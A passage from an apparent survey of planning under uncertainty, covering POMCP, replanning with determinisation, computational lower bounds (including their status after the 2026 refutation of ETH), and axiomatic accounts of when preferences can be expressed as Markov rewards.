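Silver and Veness adapted UCT to POMDPs. Their algorithm, POMCP, searches a tree of histories instead of states, so each node stands for a sequence of actions and observations. Each simulation draws a possible current state from the belief and runs from there. The planner needs only a simulator of the POMDP, not explicit transition or observation probabilities.

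Computing the belief by Bayes' rule requires summing over all the states, so POMCP represents the belief with a collection of sampled states, called particles. After each real action and observation, it picks a particle at random and simulates the same action. If the simulated observation matches the real one, it keeps the resulting state as a new particle, repeating this until it has enough particles.

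In the workshop with hidden wear, suppose the owner runs the machine once just after a repair. Of 1,000 simulated runs, about 800 leave the machine good and 200 leave it worn. About 80 of the good machines and 100 of the worn ones then produce a faulty test item. If the real item is faulty, POMCP keeps only these 180 simulations as particles. The machine is good in 80 of them, or 44%, which agrees with Bayes' rule. A very unlikely observation may match almost none of the simulations, so Silver and Veness add some particles by slightly changing existing ones.

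With an accurate belief, POMCP converges to the best policy for any finite horizon, but like UCT, it may converge slowly. Silver and Veness tested it on a problem in which a robot explores a grid on Mars and collects valuable rocks. On a small map with 12,544 states and one second per action, POMCP scored 20.7, while planners that used the exact probabilities scored about 21.4. On a map with over 7 million states, where those planners couldn't run, POMCP scored 15.3 and plain rollout scored 7.6.

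They also built a version of the video game Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states, in which the player can't see the whole maze. With no knowledge of the game beyond the simulator, POMCP averaged 260 points and plain rollout averaged 130. But in a game of Battleship with about 10¹⁸ states, the tree gave only a small advantage over rollout. The possible shots differed little in value, and the returns varied so much by chance that it was hard to tell which shots were better.

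### Ignoring chance and replanning

A much cruder approach, called determinisation, is to replace the problem with a deterministic one. The planner finds a plan for the new problem and follows it until something unexpected happens, then plans again from the state it has reached. This lets it use software for deterministic planning, which is often extremely fast.

*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a planner of this kind that won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004. That version assumed that each action would always have its most likely outcome. A later version treats every possible outcome as a separate action, so it plans as if it could choose which outcome occurs. It wasn't entered in the 2006 competition, but when Yoon and colleagues ran it on the same problems, it did better overall than all the entrants.

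Many of the competition problems suited this approach because bad luck did little harm. A robot that drops a block can pick it up again. Replanning works much less well when an unlucky outcome is irreversible. In one of the 2004 problems, a car could take either of two routes, and each stretch carried a small risk of a flat tyre. Only one route had spare tyres, and a car with a flat tyre and no spare was stranded for good. A planner that assumes the tyres will never go flat has no reason to prefer the route with spares. Both versions of FF-Replan reached the goal in only 7 of 30 trials, while another planner succeeded in all 30.

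Ignoring chance can also lead to wrong decisions when nothing irreversible happens. In the workshop, a good machine will most likely stay good when it is run, so a determinised planner treats a repair as permanent. It therefore repairs a worn machine whenever γ is above 0.6, although a repair is worthwhile only above 0.68. At γ = 0.65, it pays for a repair that isn't worthwhile every time the machine wears out, and replanning never corrects the mistake.

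Yoon and colleagues propose two improvements. One is hindsight optimisation, in which the planner samples the outcomes of chance events in advance, finds the best plan for those outcomes, and repeats this many times. It then takes the action that most often comes first in these plans. The planner can no longer choose whichever outcomes suit it, although each plan still relies on knowing what will happen.

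The other improvement is to use FF-Replan as the base policy for rollout. The planner simulates each available action with its real probabilities and uses FF-Replan to choose the actions after that, so the average results account for dead ends. Yoon and colleagues tried this on a problem from the 2006 competition in which putting down a block can set off an explosion that destroys whatever is underneath. Rollout did significantly better than FF-Replan alone.

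## What approximate planning can and cannot guarantee

The planners for large problems all have a weakness in their guarantees, such as an error that nobody can measure or a running time that grows exponentially. The difficulty may come from requiring the best policy, and accepting an approximation does sometimes help. In a discounted POMDP, no algorithm can always compare the best value with an exact threshold, but a finite search can approximate that value.

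For many kinds of problem, however, researchers have proved that no fast planner can guarantee even a near-optimal policy. The strength of these proofs depends on their assumptions. Some need no unproven assumptions, and others assume that P differs from NP or PSPACE, which nearly all experts believe. Several of the sharpest results assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which was disproved in October 2026.

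### Proofs that assume nothing

*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) shows that finding a policy within a fixed amount of the best value is EXP-hard, and so provably intractable, when the input is a factored description rather than a table of states. But a fixed amount means little without the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by a million makes an allowance of 5 equivalent to 0.000005 on the original scale. The paper also lists an infinite-horizon POMDP problem, from work by Madani, Hanks and Condon, for which no algorithm, however slow, can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best value.

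Good features seemed likely to make planning tractable. Suppose a planner has a simulator and d features for each action in each state, and the optimal action values are exactly a weighted sum of those features. The planner then has to find only d weights, however many states there are. In ordinary regression, not many more than d examples would determine them.

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2021), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that this isn't enough. With rewards between 0 and 1, a planner that always gets within 9/128 (about 0.07) of the best value must sometimes make a number of simulator queries that is exponential in either d or the horizon H, whichever gives the smaller number. The bound is on queries alone, so unlimited computing time wouldn't help.

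The construction hides one good action among a huge number of others. A d-dimensional space has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. In 2,560 dimensions, at least 485 million unit vectors can have pairwise inner products between −1/4 and 1/4. Each action gets one of these vectors as the main part of its features, and the unknown weights point along the good action's vector, so that action stands out while the others look much the same.

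Taking the secret action earns a reward and ends the game. Taking any other action for the first time earns nothing and leads one level down a tree, where the planner faces the same choice again. The other actions can earn a reward only at the last step, and then only with a tiny probability that depends slightly on the secret. The planner can try the actions one by one, which takes exponentially many queries in d, or try to measure those last rewards. The secret action's advantage shrinks by a constant factor at each step towards the end, so an advantage of at least 1/4 at the start becomes almost undetectable. If the factor is 1.5 and there are 50 steps, a reward at the bottom of the tree comes up at most about once in 1.9 billion tries.

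Planning is easier when the horizon H is short. Weisz and colleagues show that a least-squares form of value iteration gets within δ of the best value with roughly H⁵dᴴ⁺¹/δ² queries, which is polynomial in d if H is fixed.

### Proofs that assume P differs from NP or PSPACE

A proof that exact planning is hard may not rule out good approximations. In the earlier puzzle, the decision maker has to satisfy a logical condition that was picked at random and kept secret. Suppose there are no observations and 1,000 possible conditions. If the conditions can't all hold together, the best plan may still satisfy 999 of them, for a value of 0.999 instead of 1. A planner that only has to achieve 99% of the best value therefore doesn't need to determine whether all the conditions can hold together.

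Repeating the game can make the gap arbitrarily wide. Suppose chance picks a new condition in each of 10,000 rounds, and the decision maker gets the reward only for winning every round. The best value is still 1 if the conditions are compatible, but otherwise it is at most 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00005. We could therefore use a fast planner that guaranteed even 1% of the best value to decide whether the conditions are compatible, which is an NP-complete problem.

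Lusena and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value in finite-horizon POMDPs unless P = PSPACE. If the policy can use only the latest observation, the same holds unless P = NP. They advise developers not to pursue both speed and guaranteed quality, but add that existing algorithms are fast and close to optimal on many individual problems.

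A planner can also have all the information it needs but too little time to use it. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) studies problems with two or three actions and deterministic transitions, where the optimal values of both states and actions are linear in d known features. Polynomially many samples are enough to determine a good policy. But a randomised polynomial-time algorithm that finds a policy within 1/4 of the best value would imply NP = RP, which hardly anyone expects. RP is the class of yes/no questions that a fast randomised algorithm can answer without ever giving a false yes.

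The proof turns planning into a search for a solution to a 3-SAT formula, which is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z". Each state assigns true or false to every variable, and at most one assignment satisfies the whole formula. In each state, the decision maker is given a clause that is currently false and has to flip one of its three variables. At least one of the flips leads closer to the solution, because the solution makes that clause true. Reaching the solution gives a large reward. Running out of time also gives a reward, but so rarely that a polynomial-time planner will almost certainly get only zeros. These rare rewards are needed to make the values linear in the features.

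### Bounds that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P differs from NP, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in polynomial time, but a formula with n variables might take 2ⁿ steps or only 2^√n. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is the stronger assumption that, for some constant c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn). Under a strong version, SETH, no algorithm does much better than trying all 2ⁿ assignments as the permitted clause length grows. By converting formulas into planning problems, researchers could work out how long planning must take if these hypotheses hold.

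*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) gives a planner for POMDPs in which every observation carries some information about the hidden state. The planner takes about N^(log N) steps for a problem of size N. For N = 1,000, that is about 10³⁰ steps, whereas an algorithm that takes 2ᴺ steps would need about 10³⁰¹. The paper also proves that no planner can do substantially better if the exponential time hypothesis holds.

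Kane, Liu and colleagues (2023) strengthened the 2022 result in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. They showed that, if ETH holds for randomised algorithms, planning with linear optimal values takes time exponential in roughly the fourth root of d or H, whichever is smaller. Their proof splits the search into rounds, which makes the reward for running out of time exponentially rare.

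Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, asked whether it helps if the features can represent the values of every policy in a set. For policies that always take the action with the highest score, they proved, without assuming ETH, that getting within 0.05 of the best policy in the set is NP-hard. For softmax policies, which choose at random but favour higher scores, they assumed randomised ETH and derived a lower bound exponential in about the cube root of d.

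If SETH holds, replanning after a small change to an MDP can take about as long as planning from scratch. Suppose a planner has solved an MDP with S states, A actions and H steps, and then two transition probabilities change for a single action in a single state. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, showed that over a long series of such changes, keeping even a rough estimate of the best value takes time close to S × A × H per change in the worst case. Adding a new action is much easier to handle, and their fast method for that case doesn't depend on SETH.

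### The refutation and its consequences

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes both hypotheses, with a proof in Lean. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post, gives its running time for clauses of any fixed length as a polynomial times

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so no constant c can satisfy ETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another such algorithm. An internal Claude model had found its core on October 16 without human input. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported an 18-page elementary proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

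The proofs of these lower bounds on planning time assume the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). If ETH is false, the proofs no longer support the bounds, but the bounds may well still be true.

| Problem | Bound that lost its support | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Observable POMDPs of size N | about N^(log N) | no known bound rules out polynomial time |
| Linear optimal values | exponential in about the fourth root of d or H | no polynomial time unless NP = RP |
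| Linear values for softmax policies | exponential in about the cube root of d | NP-hard |
| Updating a changed MDP | nearly S × A × H per change | no comparable bound |

The new algorithm doesn't make anything faster in practice. For a million variables, the exponent is still 0.97n, ignoring the constant in the formula and taking logarithms to base 2. Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, and no computer could store a formula that large. A simpler version of the algorithm in the main text needs even larger formulas.

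The refutation also doesn't seem to have produced faster planners. The old proofs converted formulas into planning problems, but a faster planner would need to convert planning problems into formulas without adding too many variables. Computational Complexity notes that the known conversions add too many even for the travelling salesman problem, which is much easier than most of the planning problems here.

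Some of the bounds can probably be repaired. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which they prove equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below 1. The new algorithms are far slower than that. The paper also gives a general rule for converting old bounds. For example, if a proof turned formulas of size s into problems of size s², ETH ruled out times well below 2^√L for inputs of length L, and the older hypothesis still rules out 2^(L^0.49).

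The exponential bounds for linear features look suitable for this treatment, since the rule has a version for randomised algorithms, and the bound for observable POMDPs probably is too. The POMDP proof would have to turn n variables into a POMDP of size N ≈ 2^√n, and the rule covers conversions that take this long. It would then exclude planners that run in time N^((log N)^0.99), which is nearly the original bound. But nobody appears to have published this. Brunner and colleagues don't include an MDP or a POMDP in their list of problems. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovers other ETH bounds from an assumption about finding groups of mutually connected points in a network, but doesn't include an MDP or a POMDP either.

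The lower bound on updating a changed MDP is harder to re-establish under the Satisfiability Hypothesis. A planner that beat the bound would give a satisfiability algorithm with a running time like 2^(0.95n), which SETH ruled out but this hypothesis allows.

### Structure that restores guarantees

Linear features give a guarantee if they can represent the action values of every policy, not just the best one. Weisz and colleagues report that forms of approximate policy iteration then need only polynomial time and polynomially many queries. If the features are off by up to ε, the loss is on the order of √d × ε, and reducing it to the order of ε takes exponentially many queries. When rewards and transitions are deterministic, it is also enough for the optimal values to be linear in the features. Kane and colleagues cite a method by Wen and Van Roy that solves such problems in time proportional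 to d × H.

When states are hidden, Golowich and colleagues require that different beliefs about the state lead to different distributions of observations. The distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. A POMDP is observable with constant κ if, for any two beliefs, the distance between the resulting distributions of observations is at least κ times the distance between the beliefs. In the workshop, a good machine spoils 10% of its items and a worn one 50%, so κ = 0.4. If both spoiled 10%, κ would be 0 and the tests would be useless. The condition does not restrict how the states change, which is convenient because an owner can buy a better sensor more easily than change how a machine wears out.

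Informative observations gradually make the starting belief irrelevant. Suppose one owner is certain that the machine is good and another thinks the chance is 0.5. After one run and a faulty item, their beliefs are 0.44 and 0.12, and after a second run and faulty item they are 0.10 and 0.02. Golowich and colleagues prove that in any observable POMDP, the expected distance between two such beliefs shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. A planner can therefore use only a window of recent actions and observations. To get within ε of the best value with S states and H steps, the window's length has to be proportional to log(SH/ε)/κ⁴, and the number of possible windows accounts for the quasipolynomial running time. With κ = 0.4, dividing by κ⁴ makes the window about 39 times longer, so achieving the guarantee can still take a great deal of computation.

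Golowich and colleagues showed that, assuming ETH, planning can take exponential time under the weaker condition that every pair of states produces different distributions of observations. For example, four states could each give one of two signals with equal probability: state 1 gives A or B, state 2 gives C or D, state 3 gives A or C, and state 4 gives B or D. Any two states are easy to tell apart over time if the state doesn't change. But an even mixture of states 1 and 2 produces the same distribution of signals as an even mixture of 3 and 4, so κ = 0.

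Sometimes the hidden part of the state never changes. A robot without a weather sensor may face one of several MDPs each day, depending on how slippery the pavement is. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) assumes that for every state and action, the next-state distributions of any two of these MDPs differ by at least δ in total variation, which is half the distance used above. Given L MDPs, the robot can then identify the day's MDP with error probability at most ε from a history of length proportional to log(L/ε)/δ². For ten MDPs, δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, this is about 170 steps, up to a constant factor. Planning again takes quasipolynomial time, and the paper's nearly matching lower bound also relies on ETH.

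## When preferences can be written as a reward

Guarantees for approximate planners are of little use if the rewards misrepresent what the designer wants. Some goals might even be impossible to represent correctly with rewards.

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal or purpose can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected total of the rewards an agent receives, where each reward is a single number. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, dates the claim to 2004, and Abel and Herrmann (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also credit Michael Littman.

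Reward in this sense isn't the same as pleasure. Taha, reporting on a 2023 discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas, gives the example of an athlete who puts up with painful training to achieve a later goal.

### Goals as preferences

Sutton's wording is too loose to prove or refute. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) made it precise by treating a goal as a set of preferences over lotteries. A lottery assigns probabilities to histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. In a given environment, each policy produces a lottery over histories of n steps, for every n. One policy is at least as good as another if its lottery is at least as good for every n from some point onwards.

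The hypothesis is then that for every goal, there is a reward function and a discount that together rank all policies in the same order as the goal does. A reward that only puts the best policy first is not enough, because it could still rank the other policies wrongly.

Preferences between guaranteed outcomes don't determine preferences between gambles. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that if someone prefers x to y and y to z, we still don't know whether they would rather have y or a coin toss between x and z. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms, they amount to maximising the expected value of a number assigned to each outcome.

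### Completeness and transitivity

Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who is equally happy with an apple and a banana satisfies the axiom, but someone who cannot rank them, even as equal, does not.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that every goal is complete in this way. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on values that may be impossible to compare, such as happiness and justice, and ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. Incomparability differs from indifference. An extra $10 in pay would settle the choice for someone indifferent between two jobs, but probably not for someone who can't decide between a career in law and one in music.

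A planner that must choose between an action that serves justice and one that serves mercy needs some way to choose, even if the designer has not ranked them. The designer could write a reward that settles the choice, but it would include comparisons the designer never made. Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without completeness in 1962.

Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Suppose a workshop owner prefers lathe A to B, B to C, and C to A. The owner would pay a little to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and end up with the original lathe and less money.

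Indifference causes more trouble than strict preference. Few people can taste one extra grain of sugar in a coffee. If each cup has one more grain than the last, they may be indifferent between each cup and the next, yet clearly prefer the first to the thousandth. If the goal is to eat less sugar, we can say that each cup is slightly worse than the one before, even though the drinker can't taste the difference. Bowling and colleagues make a similar distinction between people's goals and their often irrational behaviour. The argument is less convincing if the drinker cares only about taste.

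### Independence

Independence requires that mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, one coin gives an apple for heads and chocolate for tails, and an equally weighted coin gives a banana for heads and chocolate for tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin.

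Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend the independence axiom with a choice between two bets on a coin toss. Both bets give the same prize on tails, but on heads one gives an apple and the other gives a banana, which the chooser likes less. They imagine that someone has already tossed the coin and hidden the result. The choice makes no difference if the coin landed tails, and the apple is better if it landed heads, so there is no reason to choose the bet that gives a banana on heads.

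The best-known counterexample comes from the economist Maurice Allais (1953). In a common version, someone draws one of 100 balls, and the payment depends on which group it belongs to:

| Option | 89 balls | 10 balls | 1 ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| Second choice, safe | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
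| Second choice, risky | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. But within each choice, the two options pay the same for the 89 balls, and the other columns are identical in both choices, so independence requires the same answer both times. Ordinary caution about money doesn't explain the pattern. A fifth million may add less utility than the first, but if that justifies the safe option in one choice, it does so in both.

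Bowling and colleagues respond with a weaker principle, sequential consistency, which follows from independence. It requires that a preference between two continuations of a history not depend on whether that history has already happened or is only a possibility. Suppose people find out whether the ball is one of the 89 before they have to choose. If it isn't, 11 balls remain, and they can have $1 million for certain or a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. This decision is the same in both cases. Someone with Allais's preferences must either abandon one of the original plans or let the decision depend on what the 89 balls would have paid. Bowling and colleagues think sequential consistency is much harder to reject than independence.

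A defender of the usual answers could say that winning nothing is worse after turning down a certain million. If we treat this as a separate outcome, the preferences may satisfy independence, but the history must then record which offers the person turned down.

Independence also implies that choosing at random between two equally good actions is as good as taking either one. Some planning and learning methods violate this by adding a bonus for the entropy of the policy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each action. The bonus favors an even choice between the two actions, which has an entropy of about 0.69, over always taking the same one, which has an entropy of zero. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies independence only to chance in the environment, and not to the policy's random choices. With that restriction, the bonus can follow from the axioms.

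### Continuity

Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. Continuity requires that, for some probability p, getting A with probability p and C otherwise is exactly as good as getting B. For example, a workshop owner might be indifferent between a quiet week and a lottery with a 90% chance of a busy week and a 10% chance of a breakdown.

Now let C be a fatal accident. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe alternative. There is then no break-even point, because the lottery is better than the quiet week when p is 1 and worse at any lower p.

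Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other three axioms still have a utility, but it may be a list of numbers instead of one. Such preferences are lexicographic, meaning that the lists are ordered like words in a dictionary, so the second number matters only when the first numbers are equal. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this result to sequences of events, where each reward is also a list.

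Few people seem to have such strict priorities. An owner who would accept no extra risk of a fatal accident, whatever the profit, would have to close the workshop. When there are finitely many policies to compare, a single reward can also put safety first if the penalty for an accident is large enough. Suppose that profits differ by at most 1,000, and that accident risks, if they differ at all, differ by at least one in a million. Any penalty above a billion then puts safety first. But smaller differences in risk need larger penalties, so no single penalty works for every problem.

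### A reward that depends on the whole history

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if some utility function u always gives a better lottery a higher expected utility. If there is a best history and a worst one, we can give them utilities of 1 and 0. The utility of any other history is then its break-even probability, the probability p at which it is as attractive as a gamble that yields the best history with probability p and the worst otherwise. Only the zero point and unit of u are arbitrary. Since u ranks every lottery, it also ranks imperfect policies reliably, which Shakerinava and colleagues count as one of the main advantages of expected utility.

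To turn this utility into rewards, let t be a transition, which consists of one observation and one action. After history h, the reward for t is the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t is the history h followed by t. When we add up these rewards, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving the utility of the whole history minus that of the empty history. Maximising the expected sum of rewards is therefore the same as maximising expected utility.

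Bowling and colleagues note that this makes the reward hypothesis trivially true. But the reward for a transition can depend on everything that came before it, so computing it may require remembering the entire history. Even with only two possible transitions per step, each of the roughly one billion 30-step histories could need its own reward value. The planning methods in earlier sections need a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest transition.

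### Temporal γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom to guarantee a Markov reward. Write t·A for the lottery A with transition t added at the start. Temporal γ-indifference requires every transition t to have a number γ(t), between 0 and 1, such that for all lotteries A and B the person is indifferent between these two options:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
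- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

For example, suppose γ(t) = 1, and let A be a holiday, B a day at work and t a day of waiting. Both options are then fair coin tosses between the holiday and work, and they differ only in whether the wait comes before the holiday or before work. The axiom requires the person not to mind which one is delayed, even if the holiday is much better.

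For other values of γ(t), it helps to write the axiom in terms of utilities. Setting the expected utilities of the two options equal and rearranging gives

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

So putting t first multiplies the difference between any two futures by γ(t), whatever those futures are. Now let A be a history h and let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0. If we write r(t) for the utility of t on its own, the equation becomes

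u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they have a utility of this form, a result called the Markov reward theorem. Bowling and colleagues prove the other direction by substituting the formula back into the axiom. The utility can be specified with one reward and one discount for each transition instead of a separate number for each history.

The preferences also determine the discount. If γ(t) is 1 for every transition, the objective is the plain sum of the rewards, which also covers the long-run average. A constant below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a value of 0 marks the end of an episode. The rewards are unique up to multiplication by a positive constant, so we can double them all without changing the preferences. Adding a constant to every reward generally changes the preferences, as it did in the maze, because longer histories gain more from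 it.

### Two coffees and a newspaper

Some ordinary preferences satisfy the first four axioms but not the fifth. Suppose someone judges lotteries by expected utility and assigns these utilities:

| History | Utility |
|---|---|
| coffee | 1 |
| coffee, then coffee | 1.5 |
| newspaper | 1 |
| coffee, then newspaper | 2 |

The theorem's formula gives two coffees a utility of 1 + γ(coffee) × 1. This must equal 1.5, so γ(coffee) = 0.5. The formula gives coffee followed by a newspaper the same utility, but this must equal 2, so γ(coffee) = 1. No value of γ(coffee) satisfies both equations, so no Markov reward on these transitions can represent the preferences.

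This person enjoys a second coffee less than the first, which is not irrational. The history-dependent reward represents this by assigning 1 to the first coffee, 0.5 to the second and 1 to the newspaper.

Bowling and colleagues give a fast algorithm that constructs rewards and discounts from preferences known to satisfy all five axioms. It finds γ(t) by comparing one occurrence of t with two in a row. For this person it would return γ(coffee) = 0.5 without checking what happens when a newspaper follows a coffee. The resulting reward would give that sequence a utility of 1.5, so a planner would rank it no higher than two coffees.

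The problem disappears if the state records whether the person has already had a coffee. The first and second coffees are then different transitions, with rewards of 1 and 0.5, and γ can be 1 throughout. As usual, recording more history in the state makes the MDP larger. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms for preferences that depend on the past through a summary updated at each step. A count of coffees would be a simple example of such a summary.

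### Other axioms for discounting

According to *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019), Tjalling Koopmans gave the first axioms for discounted sums of utility over time in 1960. Under his stationarity axiom, if two streams of consumption start with the same item, removing that item from both and moving everything else earlier must not change which stream is better. The coffee drinker violates this too, because they prefer a newspaper to a second coffee but not to a first. Koopmans's streams involved no chance, so the axioms don't directly cover an MDP.

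Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start from the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and add memorylessness, which requires that past events never change the ranking of future lotteries. They argue that if the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, it should also contain everything needed to compare futures. The coffee example is a reason to doubt this, because the number of coffees someone has had may affect how much they want the next one without affecting what the café will serve.

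Memorylessness leads to the same formula as the Markov reward theorem, except that the multiplier γ(t) can be any positive number. A stronger axiom, additivity, fixes the multiplier at 1, which gives a plain sum of rewards. If only the first and last states matter, the utility is the change in some function of the state, like the height gained on a walk. Bowling and colleagues prove that memorylessness is equivalent to their own axiom if γ(t) can also be larger than 1.

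Pitis compares prospects, each consisting of a starting state and a policy, instead of finished histories. A history can be misleading because a reckless driver who arrives safely may have the same one as a careful driver. Besides the four usual axioms, Pitis assumes that policies which produce the same behaviour are equally good, that the ranking of plans is the same just before and just after an action, and that what happens in the very distant future makes almost no difference. The resulting discount can depend on both the state and the action.

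In Pitis's main example, someone walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths and can jump down to a lower path but can't climb back up. Staying on the high path has a utility of 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. Pitis also assigns utilities to several routes that switch paths, and shows that no fixed discount factor can fit them all. If we set γ = 0.9 and choose rewards that give the right utilities for the best behaviour, staying on the high path is worth −30 instead of 50 and staying on the middle path is worth −20 instead of 0, which reverses their order. The original utilities satisfy Pitis's axioms, so the mismatch comes from requiring a fixed discount factor.

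The discount can exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the distant future eventually loses importance. Earlier authors had ruled this out because utilities would grow without limit if an action with a discount above 1 were repeated forever. Pitis replies that preferences need to cover only sequences that can happen, so a chess player has no reason to evaluate a game in which White keeps playing the same opening pawn move.

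| Account | What the preferences compare | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Koopmans | streams of consumption, without chance | the same at every step |
| Pitis | states paired with policies | depends on state and action, can exceed 1 |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | lotteries over sequences of transitions between states | depends on the transition, can exceed 1 |
| Bowling and colleagues | lotteries over sequences of observations and actions | depends on the transition, from 0 to 1 |

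Pitis also shows that a fixed discount is enough if we care only about the best policy. Let U\*(s, a) be the true utility of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and let U\*(s′) be the true utility of acting optimally from the next state s′. For any fixed γ below 1, the reward

R(s, a) = U\*(s, a) − γ × (expected U\*(s′))

makes the same policy optimal and gives it the right value in every state. But it can rank the other policies in the wrong order, as on the cliff. Pitis calls this potentially serious, since a decision maker may never find the best policy. Finding this reward also requires the optimal utilities, which are exactly what a planner usually can't compute.

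### The agent's goals and the designer's

The theorem applies whether the preferences belong to the agent or to someone else. When an agent pursues its own goals, Bowling and colleagues assume that it can work out the reward from what it observes. When a designer sets the goal, the preferences are about what the designer observes, which may be much more than the agent does.

In the workshop with hidden wear, for example, the program that controls the machine sees only the test items, while the owner eventually sees accounts that reveal the machine's condition. The owner can base the rewards on that condition, even though the program could not have worked out the rewards itself. If the owner's preferences satisfy the five axioms for histories of states and actions, some reward function on states and actions represents them. In Bowling and colleagues' setup, the designer applies the discounts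 before sending the rewards, so the agent only adds up the numbers it receives.

In the coffee example, a designer who counts the coffees can give a robot waiter a reward of 1 for serving the first and 0.5 for the second. The designer's latest observation includes the count, so the reward is Markov for the designer. But the waiter still needs access to the count, or to something that reveals it, to decide whether to bring another coffee or a newspaper.

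### How much the theorem settles

Bowling and colleagues show that the reward hypothesis holds for Markov rewards exactly when preferences satisfy the five axioms, given their interpretation of goals and of maximising reward. Abel and colleagues conclude that anyone who writes down a Markov reward is forcing a goal to fit those axioms and should check whether it really does. They call the hypothesis a "dogma" but add that it doesn't deserve the name, since Sutton offered it as a way to organise thinking about goals. They would keep rewards as one of several ways to express goals.

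Rewards are often defended for their flexibility. Lecture slides from McGill University give the examples of an animal that minimises hunger, a Go program that maximises wins and a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness, which show that one framework can cover very different agents. However, each example already describes its goal as a single quantity, so none of them tests whether preferences are complete or continuous.

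Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the words and grammar of a language, and preferences to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Two reward functions mean the same thing if they lead to the same preferences, just as an active and a passive sentence can describe the same event. Abel and Ho list other ways to express goals, including average rewards, constraints and formulas in temporal logic, and rate several of them as more expressive than Markov rewards. But they point out that expressiveness isn't the only thing that matters. Markov rewards work well with dynamic programming, which is a large part of their appeal.

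Abel and Ho also describe the link between preferences over histories and preferences over policies as only one natural choice among several. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if it is at least as good at every horizon from some point on. Suppose that, without discounting, one policy earns 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, while another earns 0.5 once and then nothing. The first policy's total alternates between 1 and 0, and the second's stays at 0.5, so neither stays ahead. The rule therefore doesn't rank them, even though the preferences over histories are complete. With a constant discount factor of 0.9, the first policy's total approaches 1/1.9, or about 0.53, so it eventually stays ahead of the second.

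## Tasks that no reward on the current state can express

The five axioms cover preferences over every possible history and lottery, which is far more than most designers have in mind. Someone programming a robot for one building, for example, wants to know whether a reward on the current state and action can express one task. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no such reward exists for some very simple tasks.

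### Three kinds of task

People often identify a task with its best policy, but that leaves the other policies unranked. In a grid with a goal and a fire, a robot that stays at the start forever does better than one that walks into the fire, though neither reaches the goal. Abel and colleagues therefore let the designer specify a task in any of three ways:

| Task | What the designer specifies | When a reward expresses it |
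|---|---|---|
| Set of acceptable policies | which policies will do | the acceptable policies tie for the highest value, and all others have lower values |
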